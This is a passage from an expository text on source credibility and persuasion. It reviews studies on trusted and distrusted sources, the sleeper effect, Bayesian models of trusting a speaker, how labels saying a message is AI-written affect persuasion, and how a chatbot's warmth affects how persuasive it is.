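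Students learned about as much from a distrusted source as from a trusted one, averaging 3.26 and 3.36 correct answers respectively on a four-question quiz. But among students who didn't already agree with an article, 50% thought its facts justified its conclusion when it was attributed to a trusted source, compared with 37% when the same article was attributed to a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust of a source interferes with accepting its message but not with learning it.

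They also recognized that their design had no neutral source for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name had increased persuasion or *Pravda*'s had reduced it.

### How large the effect is

Later research has mostly agreed with the direction of the 1951 result. Wilson and Sherrell's 1993 meta-analysis found that credible sources typically have more influence than non-credible ones. Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of studies reached the same conclusion, but also found conditions in which high credibility was a disadvantage. More recently, *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reported that a made-up article on superfoods changed German readers' attitudes more when it appeared to come from the website of the broadsheet *Süddeutsche Zeitung* than from that of the tabloid *Bild*.

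The most useful estimates of the effect's size come from *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), which pooled 53 sets of data on about 4,500 people who had read or heard the same message from a credible or a non-credible source. The credible source's advantage was d = 0.35 immediately afterwards and 0.21 about two weeks later. On the 100-point scale of the late-meals experiment, where the standard deviation was 20, those would be gaps of 7 and 4 points. The immediate advantage was 0.42 when calculated with a statistical method that allows the true effect to vary between studies.

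Kumkale and colleagues left out studies in which participants hadn't noticed the intended difference in credibility, so these figures describe only the effect of differences that people notice. The figures also compare credible sources with non-credible ones, and most of the gap may arise because non-credible sources reduce persuasion. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), which analyzed an overlapping set of studies, found that messages from credible sources persuaded people no more than messages with no source. Kumkale and Albarracín suggest that people assume a source is credible until they learn otherwise. If so, a bad reputation hurts a speaker more than a medical title helps her.

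### When credibility matters most and least

The average also hides a large difference between audiences. Kumkale and colleagues separated studies on familiar issues, such as gun control, from studies on subjects people could hardly have formed an opinion about, such as an invented product or a fictitious political dispute abroad. They also estimated how much participants knew about the general area. The table gives the credible source's advantage as d.

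| Audience | Immediately | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Credibility had by far its largest effect on people who had no opinion and knew little about the topic, and that effect shrank by more than half in two weeks. Among people who already had an opinion, how much they knew made no reliable difference to the effect of credibility. Kumkale and colleagues think people treat their existing views as a better guide than a stranger's credentials, and rely on the credentials when they have nothing better.

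Among people with prior attitudes, personal relevance made little difference to the credible source's advantage, which was 0.31 for issues of low relevance and 0.33 for issues of high relevance. This is surprising because the exam experiments in the previous section found that expertise mattered much less to involved students. The comparison is weak because it is across different studies on different topics, and relevance was not assigned at random. Still, it suggests that the exam result may not extend to issues on which people have already made up their minds.

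*Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts?* describes a field study in a university residence, where signs encouraged people to take the stairs. Some signs cited a doctor and a medical journal and others cited a student and Facebook, but the source made no difference. A source can only have an effect if people notice it, and the residents may not have read that far. They may also have trusted every sign equally, since the residence office had allowed them all.

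When people learn about the source also matters. A reader who knows from the start that an article comes from *Pravda* can doubt each claim as she reads it, whereas a reader who finds out at the end has to revise her view of claims she has already taken in. Based on this difference, *The continued influence effect and situation models* predicts that early information about a source will shape the reader's mental picture of what happened, while late information will remain a separate memory, connected to that picture only for a while.

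Credibility can even make a speaker less persuasive when people learn about it only after considering weak arguments. In a 2006 study by Tormala, Briñol and Petty, people read weak arguments carefully and thought of objections before learning who had made the arguments. Those who learned that the source was an expert were more confident in their objections than those who learned that the source was less credible, apparently because they believed they had been responding to sound information.

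The audience's own position can also reverse the usual effect of credibility. In experiments that Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt published in 1978, people who already favoured a consumer-protection bill supported it more after a message from a moderately credible source than after the same message from a highly credible one. With the less credible source, they came up with more supporting arguments of their own instead of leaving the case to an expert. The highly credible source was more persuasive, as usual, among people who opposed the bill.

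### The sleeper effect

Four weeks after the Yale students read their articles, the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. Agreement had fallen by a net 10.7 percentage points, to about 12%, for articles from trusted sources, and risen by 7.4 points, to about 14%, for articles from untrusted ones. Hovland had seen a similar pattern during the war, when an Army film appeared to have changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. He and his colleagues called this delayed increase the *sleeper effect*.

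Their first explanation was that people forget the speaker but remember what he said. The students' answers didn't fit this well, since more than half could still name the distrusted source after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people keep both memories but lose the connection between them. Someone who thinks about submarines a month later recalls the argument without thinking of *Pravda*.

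If this explanation is right, reminding listeners who the speaker was should bring the distrust back. Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Three weeks after a talk, they reminded some listeners of who had given it, then asked everyone for their opinions. Kumkale and colleagues calculated that the credible speaker's advantage had fallen from 0.35 to 0.02 among listeners who got no reminder, but was 0.75 among those who did.

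More recently, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues proposed that the sleeper effect occurs because the message and the warning about its source act as opposing communications whose influence fades at different speeds. The influence of whichever comes first tends to last longer. In 17 experiments published in 1988, they found the effect mostly when people learned the reason for doubt after the message rather than before it.

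Other researchers failed to find the effect so often that some proposed abandoning the idea. Part of the confusion was over what counts as a sleeper effect. In a *relative* sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source loses less influence over time than one from a trusted source. In an *absolute* sleeper effect, people who distrusted the source come to agree with the message more than they did at first, and this increase is larger than any change in a control group's opinions over the same period. Hovland and Weiss had no such control group, so the 7.4-point increase they found can't establish an absolute effect.

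Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets on the sleeper effect. On average, agreement rose over time by d = 0.08 both among people who had been given a reason to doubt the message and in groups that had seen no message. It fell by 0.21 among people who had a credible source. Overall, there was therefore a relative sleeper effect but not an absolute one.

An absolute effect did appear when the reason for doubt came after the message and the audience was able and motivated to think about it, with agreement rising by about 0.25. Agreement did not rise when the reason came first. The effect was also larger where the reason for doubt had cancelled out most of the message's initial influence, since otherwise there was little to recover. These results are consistent with the effect requiring people to absorb good arguments first, then reject them because of the source, and later forget why.

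These conditions are fairly unusual. An audience normally knows who is speaking before the speech begins. The average increase was only 0.02 when the reason for doubt was a non-credible source, compared with 0.22 when it was a disclaimer, such as a note saying the message was false. However, every disclaimer came after the message, so the effects of its wording and timing are hard to separate. Many studies that met one favourable condition also met the others. The typical group had 27 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

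The sleeper effect is now of interest mainly for corrections and warnings, which often come late. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, applied it to labels on false headlines. They expected that a warning given before the headline would prevent any recovery in belief. Belief still crept up over two weeks, but by less than when the warning appeared with the headline.

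### Credibility as evidence

Much of this research treats reliance on a speaker's credentials as a shortcut that people take when they can't or won't think. Ulrike Hahn, Adam Harris and Adam Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009) that this reliance is often rational. They treat a speaker's assertion as evidence, like an instrument reading, whose value depends on how reliable the speaker is. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence, then determines how much a listener should change her mind.

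A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a speaker tells the truth with probability r, and otherwise guesses, calling a claim true or false with equal chance. If the claim is true, she will say so with probability r + (1 − r)/2, which equals (1 + r)/2. If it is false, she will still call it true with probability (1 − r)/2. A listener who starts with a belief of 0.5 should, after hearing her call it true, believe it to the degree

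(1 + r)/2 ÷ [(1 + r)/2 + (1 − r)/2] = (1 + r)/2.

A speaker with r = 0.8 should therefore raise the listener's belief from 0.50 to 0.90, while a speaker with r = 0.2 should raise it only to 0.60. Responding to them equally would be a mistake, even though both said the same words and offered no reasons.

For a listener whose initial belief is p, the updated belief is p(1 + r) ÷ [p(1 + r) + (1 − p)(1 − r)]. Someone who starts at 0.9 ends up at 0.99 with the reliable speaker and 0.93 with the unreliable one, so credibility makes little difference. This resembles the weaker effect that Kumkale and colleagues found among people with prior attitudes, but the resemblance holds only for listeners who already agree. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 would move to 0.50 with the reliable speaker and 0.14 with the unreliable one, a wider gap than for someone with no opinion. Under this model, credibility would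 matter little to opponents only if they were nearly certain of their view.

The assumption that an unreliable speaker guesses is reasonable for the neighbour, who lacks knowledge, but not for the physician with monitors to sell. If unreliable, she would say that late meals are harmful whatever the evidence. Under this assumption, her warning raises a listener's belief that late meals are harmful from 0.5 to 1/(2 − r), which is 0.83 if r is 0.8 and 0.56 if r is 0.2. If she instead says that late meals are harmless, the listener in the model becomes certain of it, even when r is only 0.2, because she would say so only when telling the truth. Real speakers make honest mistakes, so certainty is too strong, but this is why arguing against one's interest is so convincing.

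Hahn, Harris and Corner also note that most reasons a speaker gives include facts the audience has to take on trust. If the physician cites a large trial of late meals, it should carry little weight with a listener who suspects she invented it, and a poor trial should carry little weight even from someone he trusts completely. The quality of the argument and the reliability of the speaker should therefore multiply each other's effect, and they found this pattern in two experiments. On this account, a listener who pays close attention to the arguments has good reason to pay attention to the speaker as well.

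The simple model leaves out those reasons. It also treats r as a single known number, but reliability varies by subject, and listeners have to estimate it partly from what the speaker says. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker's r is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and then hears her assert something he gave a 10% chance of being true. By the same arithmetic, he should think there is a 30% chance that her r is 0.8 and a 25% chance that her claim is true. Trusting her less is sensible if his doubts about the claim were well founded, but if they weren't, he will lose trust in people who could have corrected him.

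The model also does not include memory. A listener who discounted a message because of its source learns nothing over the next month that should make her believe it more, so an absolute sleeper effect is an error under the model. She can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to change her belief for a given r, but not to check whether that r is right.

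## How people treat AI as a source

Suppose the host says that an AI model wrote the talk on late meals. The model has no medical degree and sells no blood-sugar monitors, so listeners have to judge it by their beliefs about machines in general, which conflict. A listener may assume that the model has read more medical research than any physician and has no stake in when she eats. She may also suspect that it makes things up, and doubt that its advice about meals can be sincere when it has never eaten.

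To see which beliefs matter in practice, researchers keep a message the same and vary its *source label*, the statement telling the audience who or what wrote it.

### What people infer from a machine

In 2008 the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar described the *machine heuristic*, the rule of thumb that machines are objective and accurate, so what they produce probably is too. People often suspect that a human speaker has a limited view of the facts or a motive to distort them, and a machine seems to have neither.

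Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments in which Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek gave people arguments against their political views. Readers who thought an AI had written the arguments considered the source better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than did readers who thought a person had written them.

Other people trust AI less than a human expert. In February 2024, researchers in Germany showed 1,059 adults a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen and told them that the answers came from either a chatbot or a scientist. Readers rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a 7-point scale) and more objective, even though objectivity is a quality that people who use the machine heuristic attribute to machines. One explanation is a negative version of the heuristic, in which people assume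 that machines are too rigid to interpret evidence or give advice.

The favourable inferences can also be wrong. A model has no career or money to protect, but the people who write its instructions may want something from the listener. In several of the experiments below, researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds, so anyone who thought its messages were not meant to persuade was mistaken.

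### Changing only the label

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave each of 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the arguments in 2024, and the researchers corrected its factual errors by hand. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the text and others that a policy expert had. They didn't tell the rest who wrote it.

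Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger), and 0.11 points larger than with no label (from 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger). Neither difference was statistically significant. The label was believed by 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of significant differences.

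The study had no group that read nothing, so some of the 9.74-point average shift may come from asking people the same question twice. That would affect all three groups equally, so the comparison between labels would still hold. The confidence interval is a more important limit, because it includes the possibility that an AI label reduces the shift by up to 2.9 points compared with a human one, or about 30% of the average. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded readers who hadn't believed their label, the estimated reduction rose to 1.82 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063). Older readers did respond less well to the AI label than to the human one.

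The result is more informative because few people have firm views on the policies chosen, and Kumkale and colleagues found that a speaker's credibility matters most to listeners who have no opinion yet. If readers had thought an expert AI far less credible than a human expert, a gap should have appeared. However, both labels included the word "expert", and a label that said only "AI" might have done worse.

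Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a similar result with conversations. They used GPT-4o to try to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and introduced it either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. This comparison was weakened because "expert" didn't explicitly mean a human. In comments afterwards, only 45% of the people in that group clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI.

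### Opposing views and arguing back

In Lu and Tormala's experiments, 2,061 people each read an argument against a view they held, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. According to Stanford University, those who thought an AI had written the argument were more open to it than those who thought a person had, and more willing to share it or look for more information. They also felt less hostile towards the other side. Tormala's explanation is that people assume a human opponent is biased and just trying to win, so they stop listening. Greater openness doesn't show that people accepted the argument, and the researchers describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary.

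Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies with Jung that did find that people changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told them that their partner was either a chatbot or another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. Those who thought their partner was an AI also argued back less.

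The reason seems to be that people doubt they can change a machine's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded. People who disagree with a friend usually try to change the friend's mind, which requires them to come up with objections. Tomaino thinks people see little point in trying this with a machine, so they produce fewer objections and are more open to its case. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, and it means that an AI could gain influence because people think *less* of it as a conversation partner.

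Other evidence on this is weaker or points the other way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues found that people who believed they had debated an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who believed they had debated a human. But participants formed these beliefs themselves, and those who had already been persuaded may have been more willing to say their opponent was an AI. Boissin and colleagues analysed what their participants typed and found that those in the AI-label group used a slightly narrower vocabulary but no fewer of the connecting words that mark an argument.

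Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that a chatbot was less persuasive when it was labelled as an AI, the opposite of what they had expected. Participants who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 discussed it with the chatbot. Their belief fell by about 7 points when they knew it was an AI, and by about 13 when they thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. None of these is a medical authority, so the human label probably didn't work by suggesting expertise. Participants found the supposed human more neutral and less threatening to their freedom to decide. They argued back against the supposed human no more than against the AI, and perhaps slightly less.

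Ballot and colleagues may have enlarged this gap by excluding 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the group told their partner was human. They made no equivalent exclusion from the AI group. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them would make the human label look more effective. Those excluded did not differ reliably from the rest in initial belief, age or education, but they may have differed in traits the researchers didn't measure. A working paper by Goel and colleagues, which Boissin and colleagues cite, gives the result some support. In it, AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when people thought they came from a human expert.

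### Lower ratings for AI

Penalties for AI are more consistent when researchers ask people to rate a text or its author. Kim, Lee and Park pooled 31 studies of news and found that people considered both the source and the article slightly less credible under an AI label than under a human one. The penalty was larger when a human had actually written the article, so flaws in machine writing can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Huang's earlier analysis of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small loss of credibility. Machine authorship had no overall effect on how people evaluated the news itself, but it lowered evaluations of social and political stories.

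Part of the penalty comes from what readers think the label means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label reduced belief in headlines even when they were true or a human had written them. In a second study, they gave some readers a definition of "AI-generated". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, readers were sceptical if they got no definition or one that said AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not if the definition said AI had only improved the clarity and style.

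In politics, people may also object to being contacted by a machine at all. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described a campaign contact to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. They varied whether the contact came from a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade. In both countries, people judged contact by a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their autonomy. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. The researchers suggest that voters expect campaigners to have convictions and to be accountable for what they say. Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the experiment measured reactions to the idea of being contacted by one, not whether it would have persuaded them.

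In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels affect how well people judge reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as the claim that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw all the comments with the same one of four labels, or with no label. The table gives average ratings on 5-point scales.

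| Label | Logical accuracy of flawed comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, so this is better described as a bonus for humans than as a penalty for machines. Only flawed comments received the bonus. Readers gave sound comments about 3.8 whatever the label, but they rated flawed comments about 1.4 points lower without a label and only half a point lower under the human label. The two groups that saw mainly human authorship also finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the others. The smaller gap in ratings and the shorter time are what one would expect if the human label led people to examine the comments less closely.

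Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels, which had misled people, hardly changed the models' ratings in this task, though some models were stricter than others. Other researchers have found that labels do affect models' judgements of trust.

In an experiment with Chinese social media posts, researchers showed 433 people eight posts about food and health, four true and four false, and randomly added a red notice saying that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale and *raised* the credibility of false ones, so readers became worse at telling them apart. Readers who cared more about the topic were not consistently better protected against this effect. The researchers suggest that the notice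 made false claims seem objective and deprived true explanations of a human expert's authority. A simpler possibility is that it made people less sure of their own judgement, which would move all the ratings towards the middle. Both sets of ratings had room to move that way, because the researchers had chosen true posts that scored high in a pretest and false ones that scored low.

### Why the results differ

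Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. When people are asked to rate the credibility of a source or text, they often rate AI lower. Attitude change depends on whether they can answer the argument, so a reader may distrust an AI author and still find its evidence on student athletes convincing. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's ratings of political messages poorly predict which messages persuade. In their own study, however, readers rated the message as equally accurate under all three labels, so an AI label doesn't always lower ratings either.

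The choice of measure can't explain the COVID-19 result, where the label affected belief itself, but the topic may. Ballot and colleagues point out that people are warier of algorithms in health care than elsewhere, and that someone with a personal stake may examine both the source and the arguments more closely. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. Doubts about the machine may have mattered less in Tomaino's studies, because nobody's health or identity depends on whether the evening is the best time to exercise.

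The conversational format can't by itself determine whether an AI label makes a message more persuasive. Of the three conversational experiments described here, one found an advantage for the AI label, one found no difference and one found an advantage for the human label. Conversation still matters because it lets people argue back. Someone reading an article can think of objections but has nobody to convince, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Any reduction in counterarguing should therefore help AI mainly in conversation.

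Whether AI is more persuasive than a human probably also depends on the human. Tomaino's participants compared AI with a stranger who disagreed with them, and Lu and Tormala's compared it with a person making the opposing case. Both people are easy to dismiss as partisan. Gallegos and colleagues compared AI with a policy expert, whom readers had less reason to dismiss. AI can therefore be more persuasive than one human source but not another.

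A meta-analysis of experiments on how consumers respond to AI labels found a small average penalty (d = −0.21), but the predicted range for a new experiment ran from a very large penalty (−1.20) to a large benefit (0.78). The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular label. People's views of AI are also changing. Ballot and colleagues suspect that disappointing experiences and bad press have made people more cautious. Gallegos and colleagues surveyed Americans in July 2024, and views may have shifted since then.

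### AI ratings as a cue

An AI system can also influence people by judging what someone else has said. If a chatbot rates a headline "inaccurate" without explaining why, the reader gets a cue about the headline but no argument against it.

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines for accuracy. One group saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Another saw political-bias labels from Ground News, which classifies news coverage by political leaning, and a third saw the same labels reversed. A control group saw no ratings or labels. The researchers also varied the number of likes, shares and comments.

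Readers' ratings closely followed ChatGPT's verdicts, while the numbers of likes, shares and comments had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy. ChatGPT's feedback had similar effects across the political spectrum, but the Ground News labels were less persuasive to conservatives. This suggests that people treat a chatbot as a fairly neutral judge, as the machine heuristic predicts.

The claim in the title that AI outranks institutions is harder to support. Averaged over all the headlines, the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT did. The comparison is also unfair, because the labels rated bias while ChatGPT judged accuracy. And because ChatGPT chose its own verdicts, readers may have doubted some of the headlines it called inaccurate even without seeing the verdict. Assigning verdicts at random would separate their effect from that of the headlines'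 plausibility.

Relying on such a verdict can be as reasonable as relying on a physician's title. But a mistaken physician misleads her own patients, while one widely used model can give the same mistaken verdict to everyone who asks.

### Disclosure as a safeguard

The EU's AI Act requires labels on certain AI-generated content, China requires service providers to mark it, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 proposed similar rules. People may want to know when they are reading AI-generated text or talking to an AI, and that may be enough to justify the labels. But the labels look weak as a defence against persuasion. Most of these proposals would leave human writing unlabelled, so the relevant comparison is between an AI label and no label. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, that difference was about a tenth of a point. If Tomaino is right, telling people that their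 conversation partner is an AI could even make them easier to persuade.

Images may be an exception. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) found that labels on misleading AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded something that happened, and an AI label removes that reason to believe it. An argument about drug prices doesn't depend on its author in the same way, since readers can check its facts and reasoning whoever wrote it.

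If AI labels also lower trust in true headlines, a newspaper that discloses its use of AI loses readers' confidence, while a propagandist who ignores the disclosure rule does not. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier fact-checking research in which flagging some false stories made the unflagged ones seem truer. AI labels could have the same side effect, since no platform will catch every AI-written post. The advantage of being labeled human-written adds to the problem, because anyone can put that label on a bad argument.

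People may not notice a label. In another experiment in Germany, 508 adults read a chatbot's answers about sunscreen, and some first saw a warning that its data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen the warning, but excluding them did not change the result.

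Learning about a system's slant or purpose may affect people more than learning that it is a machine. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people discussed their political and economic misconceptions with a language model. Those who had first received the stronger of two messages about the model's political bias rated it as less persuasive than the control group did (d = −0.31). In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people also judged contact from a campaign more harshly when they were told openly that it was meant to persuade, whether a human or a chatbot would make the contact. An "AI-generated" label on the late-meals talk would leave out this kind of information. If a company that sells blood-sugar monitors had written the model's instructions, listeners would find it more useful to be told that.

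## Likability and warmth

People learn one fact about a speaker from a source label and more from how the speaker treats them, including whether they like the speaker. *Likability* is how pleasant and friendly someone seems. AI researchers more often study *warmth*, which also includes goodwill, the impression that the speaker wishes the listener well.

Liking a speaker is different from trusting one. Patients may dislike the physician who warns against late meals because she is curt, yet still believe everything she tells them. They may adore a colleague of hers who tells wonderful stories, but doubt what he says because he exaggerates. Similarity and good looks may lead people to like a speaker, but neither is necessary. A patient might like the physician because they both grew up on farms or because she has a pleasant face, but people also like many speakers who are neither similar to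 them nor good-looking.

Researchers find it hard to separate likability from other speaker qualities such as trustworthiness. *Vividness, Social Presence, and Persuasion* (Skalski and Tamborini, 2005) measured likability by asking how likable, warm, friendly and sincere a speaker seemed, and sincerity is a large part of trustworthiness. An experiment on likability may therefore partly measure the effect of trust.

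Social psychologists distinguish warmth from *competence*, the impression that a person is able to carry out their intentions. Competence is close to what Hovland called expertise. A cue can raise one and lower the other. For example, a smiley in a doctor's letter might make the doctor seem warmer but less competent.

### Why people agree with speakers they like

Chaiken's explanation is that listeners apply the rule "people generally agree with people they like". The rule has some basis, since friends tend to share tastes and values. A friend's opinion of a film is therefore a fair guide to one's own, but her opinion about blood sugar is useful only if she knows something about the subject.

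A charming speaker may also put people in a good mood, and they may come to feel better about what she proposes without applying any rule of thumb. People may also argue back less against someone they like, looking for fewer faults in her argument out of courtesy or because they would rather not find any.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If listeners are using a rule, likability should matter less when they have a stake in the issue, which is roughly what Chaiken found in 1980. If they are arguing back less, likability should help weak arguments most, because strong ones prompt fewer objections to begin with. Most of the experiments below used a single set of arguments, so they can't test the second prediction.

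### Flattery and similarity

Researchers have often used praise to make a speaker likable. In Skalski and Tamborini's experiment, as in Chaiken's, the likable administrator praised the university's students and the unlikable one criticised them. Neither experiment had a neutral speaker, so we can't tell whether praise increased persuasion or criticism reduced it.

People may also value a speaker's goodwill when it isn't directed at them. In *Effect on opinion change of the communicator's liking for the audience*, Mills gave college women a speech that a man had supposedly delivered to either business or engineering students. The women agreed with him more when they had read that he liked those students than when they had read that he disliked them. Perhaps they assumed that people give honest advice to those they like, which is close to Aristotle's reason for including goodwill in character.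 Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because the goodwill was toward other people.

A language model has no home town or childhood, so it can only really be similar to a user in how it writes or what opinions it expresses. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites contrasting results for the two. In a 2025 study, people relied less on models that imitated their social group's variety of English. In a 2026 study, people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. Users may see an imitated dialect as an act, but they have little reason to object when an assistant agrees with them.

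### Likable speakers in print, audio and video

In 1983, Chaiken and Alice Eagly tested whether likability matters more when people can see or hear the speaker. A background interview first made the speaker seem likable or unlikable. Students then received his speech of about 700 words in print, on audiotape or on videotape. It gave five arguments for switching their university to trimesters, a topic they found moderately involving. Afterwards they rated their agreement and spent three minutes listing their thoughts. Skalski and Tamborini later adapted this procedure.

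According to Skalski and Tamborini, a likable speaker was more persuasive on audiotape and videotape than in print, while an unlikable speaker was more persuasive in print. Chaiken and Eagly concluded that hearing or seeing a speaker makes him more prominent, so people rely more on their feelings about him, but they didn't measure that prominence directly.

Accounts of the audio result differ. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) groups audio with print and describes only video as favouring the likable speaker. *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics* (2006) suggests that a voice is enough to make likability matter more. Female students either heard or read an advertisement for a mobile phone, and the listeners were influenced more by the source's likability, and less by the source's expertise, than the readers were.

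If a face works by drawing attention to the speaker, a bigger face should have a bigger effect. Skalski and Tamborini tested this with 152 students, who read the trimester speech or watched it on a 10-inch, 20-inch or 50-inch screen. When the speaker was disliked, students who saw a larger picture felt more strongly that he was in the room with them, and those who felt this had fewer favourable thoughts about his arguments. This fits the idea that feelings about a speaker can bias how people judge what he says.

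The liked speaker did not benefit from larger pictures as expected. They drew more attention to him, but students who paid him more attention had more negative thoughts about him and fewer favourable ones about his case. Students who only read his speech rated him 9.9 out of 15 for how pleasing he was, while those who saw him on the largest screen rated him 7.5. He may have been less appealing to watch than the interview had led them to expect. The researchers assigned only the speaker's likability and the medium, so the links between attention and thoughts are correlations. Each of the eight groups had only 19 students.

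For AI, these results suggest that likability should matter least in text chat and more for voice assistants and avatars. They also suggest that a face or voice that irritates users can make a message less persuasive than the same words in plain text. Stiff and Mongeau add that no medium is more persuasive overall, and that people understand difficult material better in writing. An avatar explaining a mortgage could therefore be less persuasive than text, even if users like it, because the explanation is harder to follow.

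But the comparison with print may not fully apply to chatbots. In the 1983 study, readers learned about the speaker from the interview and then read his speech in print, with no face or voice to remind them of him. A chatbot can praise the user in every reply, so the user can keep noticing its friendliness even in text.

### A friendly chatbot against expert advice

Yazan and colleagues tested written warmth with 407 UK adults. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning an automatic flood barrier. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and repeated the decision and the rating.

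The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It gave everyone the same prewritten arguments and varied only their presentation. With some participants it was warm, opening with praise such as "Great question" and adding emojis. With others it mentioned their work, studies or hobbies and explained the arguments with analogies drawn from them. The remaining participants got both treatments or neither. The table shows how many points confidence in the experts fell on average.

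| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No reference to the user's background | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| References to the user's background | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. After adjustment for participants' personality, knowledge of AI and use of chatbots, adding warmth alone made it 7.7 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.3), and adding references to the user's background alone made it 7.6 points less persuasive (1.0 to 14.2). Adding both made it 3.6 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

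Yazan and colleagues say that combining warmth with the use of people's backgrounds restored the assistant's persuasiveness. Their evidence is a significant interaction between the two features (p = 0.014). But adding warmth to the assistant that already used people's backgrounds increased its effect by only 4 points, and adding backgrounds to the warm assistant increased its effect by about the same amount. Neither increase was significant.

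The average effect of warmth is less surprising and probably more reliable. Across both kinds of explanation, the warm assistant was 1.9 points less persuasive than the neutral one (interval from 6.5 points less to 2.8 points more), so greetings, praise and emojis are unlikely to have a large average benefit in this setting. The study had no control group, so some of the change in the table might have happened without the assistant.

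The four groups did not differ reliably, however, in how often people switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Of the 291 people who had first approved it, 57% rejected it after the conversation, and the share was between 54% and 60% in every group. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. With only about 70 initial approvers per group, the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. It is also possible that a change of a few points in confidence in the experts is seldom enough to turn an approval into a rejection.

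### Why warmth might have backfired

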